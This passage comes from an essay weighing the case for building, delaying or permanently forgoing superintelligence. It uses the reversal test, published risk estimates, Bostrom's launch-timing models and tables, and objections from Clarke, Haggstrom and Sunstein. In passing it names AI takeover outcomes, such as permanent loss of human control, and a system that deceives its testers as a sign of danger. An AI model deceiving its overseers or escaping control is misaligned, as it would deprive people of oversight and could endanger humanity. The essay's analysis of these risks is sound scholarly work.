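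The numerator, G − S, is what people give up by abstaining from a superintelligence that would have gone well. The danger matters to the argument only if G − S is more than zero, so anyone who relies on the danger concedes that the no-loss claim is false. Someone can consistently use the danger as a fallback, by saying that little would be lost and that the danger would be too great even if a lot were. But then the case for abstaining rests on the danger for anyone who doubts that little would be lost.

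People who argue this way can also answer the reversal test. They can say that weaker AI would be worse and that stronger AI would be better if it were safe, but that trying to build it is a bad gamble. This position doesn't imply that the present level of AI is a local optimum.

### The dangers of going without

Bostrom and Ord discuss the same argument as an objection to human enhancement. They imagine a society that is probably not at a peak but doesn't know which of two curves describes its situation. On one curve a small step makes things better, and on the other it makes them much worse. They concede that it may be prudent not to take the step if the society suspects that the possible gains are small and the possible losses very large.

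They doubt that this describes cognitive enhancement, because its uncertain effects could be better than expected as well as worse, as their story of the *Australopithecus* tribe was meant to show. They also suspect that people find the harms easier to imagine than the benefits. Combined with loss aversion, this could produce a particularly strong status quo bias.

Bostrom and Ord's other reply is that it would be difficult to make a case against enhancement even if moral judgements should be averse to risk and we ignored every benefit of greater intelligence except safety. They reason that cleverer people would be better at stopping pandemics and might notice dangers that nobody has yet understood. We have to count the risks that a change removes as well as the risks it creates.

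The same is true of S. Suppose that without superintelligence there is a 25 per cent chance that a plague or a war ends civilisation, and that its future is worth 8 if neither happens. Then S is 6, and with G at 10 and D at 0 the threshold is 40 per cent. Ignoring the risk of plague or war would make S 8 and the threshold 20 per cent.

However, Bostrom and Ord's reply is much weaker for superintelligence than for making people cleverer. If survival is all that matters, and a successful superintelligence would remove every other danger, building it makes humanity safer only if doing so is less likely to cause disaster than all other dangers combined. Bostrom and Ord could assume that their therapy was medically safe, so the chance that it would cause disaster was small. Nobody can assume this about superintelligence, because its safety is the main point in dispute.

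### Clarke's revised test

Steve Clarke, who defended the reversal test against the comparison with creationism, argues in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement* (2016) that Bostrom and Ord need to reword the test and clarify the burden of proof it places on critics. He also argues that critics can meet this burden in a way Bostrom and Ord overlooked.

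Bostrom and Ord ask people to consider a change in some quantity as if it would happen exactly as planned. In practice, people can only attempt a change, and the attempt can backfire. Suppose that slightly more intelligence would be worth 3 and slightly less would be worth −3. An attempt to raise it succeeds 60 per cent of the time and otherwise does damage worth −10. On average, the attempt is worth 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 10 = −2.2. Someone can therefore reject both this attempt and any attempt to lower intelligence while believing that slightly more intelligence would be better than the present level.

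Critics also have a lighter burden of proof than Bostrom and Ord's wording suggests. Taken literally, it requires them to explain why our position "cannot be improved" by changing the quantity. But critics who expect an attempt to do more harm than good have not claimed that improvement is impossible, so they should only have to explain why they expect the attempt to go badly.

Opponents of a change might say that deliberate changes to complicated things tend to have bad side effects. An enthusiast might reply that most such changes in medicine and education have turned out well. Both rely on intuitions about risk, and reversing the direction of the change doesn't tell us which intuition is better. Clarke concludes that the reversal test is useful in fewer cases than Bostrom and Ord thought, and that it cannot settle disputes of this kind.

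I think he is right about this, but we can still examine a critic's intuition. Status quo bias could make the critic overestimate how often attempts backfire. We can look for this bias by asking whether they are equally wary of attempts to improve schools or develop new vaccines. If not, they need to explain what makes this attempt more dangerous.

### Does evidence about AI break the stalemate?

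Nobody has tried to raise a whole population's intelligence with gene therapy, so arguments about the risks rest mostly on intuition. By contrast, researchers have studied AI systems closely for years, and many of them have given numerical estimates of the danger.

The notes to *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) list several personal estimates. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, thinks the chance of human extinction within the next decade is greater than 10 per cent. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance at about 50 per cent without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly puts it at 70 per cent within three years if governments neither regulate AI nor coordinate a slowdown.

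Surveys produce lower figures. According to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), median forecasts of extinction are often around 5 per cent, but between 38 and 51 per cent of more than 2,700 researchers surveyed saw at least a 10 per cent chance of extinction or a comparably bad outcome, such as a permanent loss of human control. The paper uses 15 per cent as the chance of a catastrophe.

If D is 0, never building superintelligence is better than building it now only if S is greater than (1 − p) times G.

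| Chance of disaster | Never building beats building now if S is more than |
|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 95 per cent of G |
| 15 per cent | 85 per cent of G |
| 50 per cent | 50 per cent of G |
| 70 per cent | 30 per cent of G |

So the smaller the danger, the closer someone who would never build superintelligence has to come to the no-loss claim. Someone who accepts the 5 per cent figure and still wants to give up superintelligence permanently has to believe that even the best superintelligence would add very little, or that a disaster would be much worse than a future of no value. Someone who accepts 70 per cent can think that superintelligence would make the future three times as good and still refuse to build it.

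The evidence therefore partly resolves the stalemate. Two people with opposite feelings about technology can agree on what would count as a sign of danger, such as a system that deceives its testers, and change their estimates of the risk when they see it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* uses such estimates in a model of rival countries. Each country compares the chance of catastrophe with a threshold that depends partly on how far one country leads the other. When the chance is above a country's threshold, pausing is its best response even if it cares only about its own interests.

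But the estimates still differ by a factor of fourteen, and people who study the same systems disagree about what they show. The estimates are also mostly about building soon. Williams's figure would presumably be lower if governments did coordinate a slowdown, which supports a slowdown but not permanent refusal. The case for permanent refusal requires an estimate of the danger after decades of further research, which these figures don't provide. No study of AI systems has established how large G − S is, either.

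### The patient and the surgeon

Bostrom's paper on the timing of superintelligence is the most detailed attempt to put numbers on both sides. Other writers had compared building superintelligence to Russian roulette, in which a player risks death for little gain. Bostrom compares it to heart surgery, which may kill a patient who would otherwise die of disease within months. Likewise, the 170,000 deaths a day that Bostrom counts against delay would continue forever if people gave up superintelligence and found no other remedy.

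He begins with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it, and counts only the years of life that people now alive can expect. World life expectancy at birth is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30, so he gives the average person 40 more years without superintelligence. He supposes that with superintelligence, medicine could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country. Such people have roughly a 0.07 per cent chance of dying each year. If that chance never rose with age, they would live about another 1,400 years on average.

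If S is 40, G is 1,400 and D is 0, the threshold is 1,360/1,400, or 97 per cent. Launching at once would then raise people's life expectancy even if it were very likely to kill them all. Bostrom considers 1,400 years a cautious figure, because a superintelligence might also prevent accidents and infections.

This result depends almost entirely on ending ageing. If superintelligence added only 20 years, so that people could expect 60 more years instead of 40, Bostrom's threshold would be 33 per cent. It would rise to 67 per cent if each later year were also worth twice as much as a year now, and to 93 per cent if each were worth ten times as much.

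The result also depends on what medicine could do without superintelligence. If researchers using narrower tools could raise life expectancy to 700 years, the threshold would fall from 97 to 50 per cent, since S would then be half of G. Bostrom agrees that medical progress could matter in this way. He writes that if we became confident that the rate of age-related decline would drop by 90 per cent within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years before launching superintelligence, because most people would still be alive to benefit. This supports the hope that controllable tools can supply most of what others want from superintelligence. But Bostrom thinks such a breakthrough is more plausible if superintelligence is still several decades away.

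### How long to wait

Patients can have an operation today, refuse it, or wait for a better surgeon, although the disease may kill them first. Similarly, in Bostrom's next model, safety research reduces the chance of disaster by the same fraction every year, while people go on dying at the usual rate.

Let m₀ be the yearly death rate now (1/40) and m₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400). If research cuts the remaining risk by a fraction g each year, let r be −ln(1 − g), which is the same speed expressed as a continuous rate. Rearranging Bostrom's formula for the best launch date gives a simple rule, which is to launch as soon as the chance of disaster has fallen to

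(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

When research makes no progress, r is zero and the rule gives 97 per cent again. The faster research goes, the lower the risk people should wait for, because each extra year of waiting reduces the risk by more.

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch when risk is down to | Wait if risk starts at 20 per cent | Wait if it starts at 50 per cent | Wait if it starts at 80 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
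| None | 97 per cent | None | None | None |
| 1 per cent | 69 per cent | None | None | 14 years |
| 10 per cent | 19 per cent | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50 per cent | 3 per cent | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90 per cent | 1 per cent | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long waits make sense only when the danger starts high and research reduces it slowly but steadily. If research is very fast, a short wait gives people most of the safety they can get, and if it is very slow, people die during the wait while the danger barely falls.

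In Bostrom's model, never launching is best only in an extreme case, where the danger starts at 99 per cent and research does nothing to reduce it. If research reduced the danger by even a tenth of one per cent a year, waiting 58 years would be best.

The threshold falls if people care less about distant years than about near ones. If they discount the future by 3 per cent a year, the 1,400 years count for about 33 and the 40 years for about 18, which lowers the threshold from 97 to 44 per cent. If the danger is then 50 per cent and research does nothing to reduce it, people should never launch. If the danger is 80 per cent and falls by a tenth of one per cent a year, they should wait 612 years. Everyone now alive would almost certainly be dead by then, so for them the wait would amount to giving up superintelligence.

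Discounting doesn't always favour caution, though. If life after a successful launch would be twice as good as life now, the threshold returns to about 72 per cent. If it would be better still, impatient people may want to launch sooner than patient ones, because they don't want to wait for the improvement.

Permanent refusal is therefore the best choice in these models only if the danger is high and research barely reduces it. Yudkowsky and Soares believe the danger is high but not that research barely reduces it, since they expect people to build superintelligence eventually. A defender of permanent refusal has to believe both or reject the way Bostrom counts gains and losses.

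Later models add detail but do not reverse the pattern. They are the basis for Bostrom's advice to pause briefly once the real system exists. In many of his scenarios, it is also best to speed up the work before then.

The best launch date also differs from person to person. An 80-year-old with cancer has little to lose from an early launch and may not live to see a late one, whereas a healthy teenager has time to wait. Bostrom argues that if society gives extra weight to the worst off, it should move faster, because the poor, the old and the sick tend to gain the most and be the least able to wait. He rejects the opposite view, which he calls the "full cup", that a person who has lived for about 70 years gains little from living longer. Accepting that view would make the best delay considerably longer, mainly because an early launch would endanger young people who have not yet had their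 70 years. Bostrom thinks it confuses age with the illness and loneliness that often come with age. He cites a study of hospital patients over 80, most of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

### Ninety-seven deaths for three long lives

Bostrom says in a footnote that his chance of disaster can also stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies at launch. Critics have used this to construct an exchange that nearly everybody would find monstrous. Suppose we could give 3 per cent of people 1,400 more years each by killing the other 97 per cent today. The average remaining life would rise from 40 years to 42. In the simplest model, the exchange is therefore worth making, and exactly as good as a launch with a 97 per cent chance of killing everyone.

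The critics add that the launch is worse than the killings, which would leave millions of survivors who could have children and carry on human history, while a failed launch would leave nobody to do so. So if we reject the killings and care even slightly about what happens after our own deaths, it seems we should reject the launch too.

Bostrom has replied that the simple model was meant to show only that life expectancy would go up, not that a 97 per cent risk is acceptable, and that it leaves out fairness and risk aversion. He also thinks that killing a randomly chosen group may be morally different from letting technology develop, even when the expected results are the same. He notes that some egalitarians care about how unequal people end up as well as whether they had equal chances.

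The difference between killing and letting a risk arise explains part of our horror at the exchange, but it doesn't answer the critics on the comparison of outcomes, where their case is strong. Their objection also applies beyond the simple model. If the danger starts at 50 per cent and research reduces it by 5 per cent a year, then under the rule above we would launch with a 32 per cent chance of killing everyone, although a few more decades of research would have removed most of that risk.

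Haggstrom, a Swedish mathematician who has long worked on existential risk, objects to the paper on three grounds in *Full speed ahead!*. He first notes that Bostrom counts only people alive today, after years of stressing the vast number who might live later. Bostrom acknowledges that he has left the wider view for future work, but Haggstrom thinks a writer is responsible for what he chooses to publish first.

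Second, Haggstrom objects that Bostrom measures people's well-being and mostly ignores their preferences. Haggstrom expects that ordinary people, if asked, would refuse even a 1 per cent chance of dying in an AI disaster in 2030 in return for living to 1,000, and would think the question mad. Bostrom suggests that people's concern for others may roughly cancel out, because the young want their parents to live and the old want their grandchildren to be safe. But this covers only concern for people who already exist, and many people also want their family, their country or humanity to continue after them.

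Haggstrom's third objection is about consent. A patient decides whether to have the operation, whereas a company that launched superintelligence would be making that decision for everyone. Haggstrom acknowledges that requiring every person on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, so he asks for the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom has answered that calculating what is at stake can help people decide, whoever should make the decision. That is a fair defence of the calculation, but it doesn't answer Haggstrom's demand for consent. A majority might refuse because of status quo bias, but the company would still need their permission, just as a surgeon would need a biased patient's.

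Finally, some critics point out that death may not be the worst outcome. A few people who controlled a superintelligence might use it to dominate everybody else for ever. If the average disaster were as bad as 1,400 good years are good, the threshold in Bostrom's simplest model would be 1,360/2,800, or about 49 per cent.

### What later generations would lose

Someone who counts future people as much as present ones reaches very different conclusions about waiting. Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) argued that every second of delay in settling the galaxies wastes resources that could have supported an enormous number of lives. He still thought safety should come far ahead of speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of ten million years wastes only about 1 per cent of what they could provide. Reducing the chance of losing everything by one percentage point would more than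 make up for that loss.

Suppose that the chance of disaster is 50 per cent and that research reduces it by a tenth each year. People who count only their own expected years should wait about nine years and launch at a risk of 19 per cent. People who count the whole future should wait about 170 years, until the risk is roughly one in a hundred million, if that future could last a billion years, its value is proportional to how much of it remains, and nothing else threatens it. If there is also a one-in-a-thousand chance each year that something else will destroy humanity, their best wait is about 38 years, with a risk at launch of just under 1 per cent.

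Most people care about later generations as well as themselves. Suppose they would give up a tenth of their own expected years to make things safer for those generations. With the same starting figures, they would wait nearly 20 years instead of nine and launch at a risk of about 6 per cent instead of 19. A fairly small concession to the future therefore makes Bostrom's short delays much longer, which supports his critics. It also supports his own caution that his analysis does not, by itself, justify any particular policy.

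Neither view gives much support to giving up superintelligence permanently. If a successful superintelligence would allow a billion years of flourishing, and a world without it would last only the ten thousand years that H.F. hopes for, S is a tiny fraction of G. Never building it would then be better only if the chance of disaster could never fall below about 99.999 per cent. Someone who counts future generations should be willing to wait a very long time, but has an even stronger reason to build superintelligence eventually than Bostrom's patient has to have the operation.

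A relinquisher could answer that people might settle the galaxies without superintelligence, only more slowly. If a world without it could achieve half as much, the threshold would be 50 per cent. If such a world could achieve 99 per cent as much, the threshold would be 1 per cent, and permanent refusal would be sensible on almost any of the researchers' estimates. But 99 per cent is a hopeful value for S, within 1 per cent of the no-loss claim, and supporting it would require evidence that such a civilisation could survive its other weapons and accidents for as long as one protected by a superintelligence.

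### How much caution is reasonable?

So far the calculations have treated a life of 1,400 years as 35 times as valuable as one of 40. Few people value extra years that way. As Bostrom says, most would refuse a coin toss that doubled their remaining years on heads and killed them immediately on tails.

He allows for this by giving extra years less and less weight as a life gets longer. With the value he takes from studies in health economics, doubling a life makes it about 1.67 times as good, so a person would want at least a 60 per cent chance of doubling their life before gambling it. In the simplest model, this lowers the threshold only from 97 to 93 per cent. For somebody far more cautious, who would want a 93 per cent chance of doubling, the threshold is about 30 per cent. Irving's estimate is above that threshold, so it would be a reason for that person never to launch, while Hubinger's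 lower limit is below it.

Risk aversion can therefore strongly support the argument from unequal risks, but only if it is much stronger than the studies suggest, or if people think humanity should be more careful with its existence than individuals are with their own lives. The second idea is reasonable. When one person dies taking a gamble, others can carry on what that person cared about, but a failed launch might leave nobody to do so. Even so, this is a reason for great caution about any threat to humanity's survival, including threats that superintelligence might remove.

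The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made a similar complaint about the precautionary principle, which holds that governments should act against possible dangers before anyone has proved them. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), he argued that strong versions of the principle give no guidance because every option carries risks. For example, strict testing of new medicines protects patients from harmful drugs but also delays drugs that would have saved lives. Sunstein thought the principle seems helpful only because people notice some risks and overlook others. They tend to overlook the benefits they give up by leaving things as they are, partly because of loss aversion.

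The charge applies to anyone who counts the deaths that superintelligence might cause and forgets those it might prevent. It doesn't apply to Yudkowsky and Soares, who discuss the lost benefits at length and want people to have them later. It does apply to an enthusiast who cites the daily death toll as a reason to hurry and never mentions extinction, because that person is also taking precautions against only one danger.

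Sunstein did accept a narrower rule for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. In such cases it may be reasonable to choose the option whose worst result is least bad. This rule may not let opponents of superintelligence avoid estimating p. The worst result of building superintelligence is that everyone dies or lives in misery, but the worst result of never building it may also be that everyone dies, in a pandemic or a war that a superintelligence could have prevented. If the worst results are equally bad, the rule favours neither option. If misery under a hostile superintelligence is worse than extinction, the rule favours abstaining, but only if no tyranny could do something equally terrible with lesser technology. Showing that one of these outcomes is more likely than another would again require estimating probabilities.
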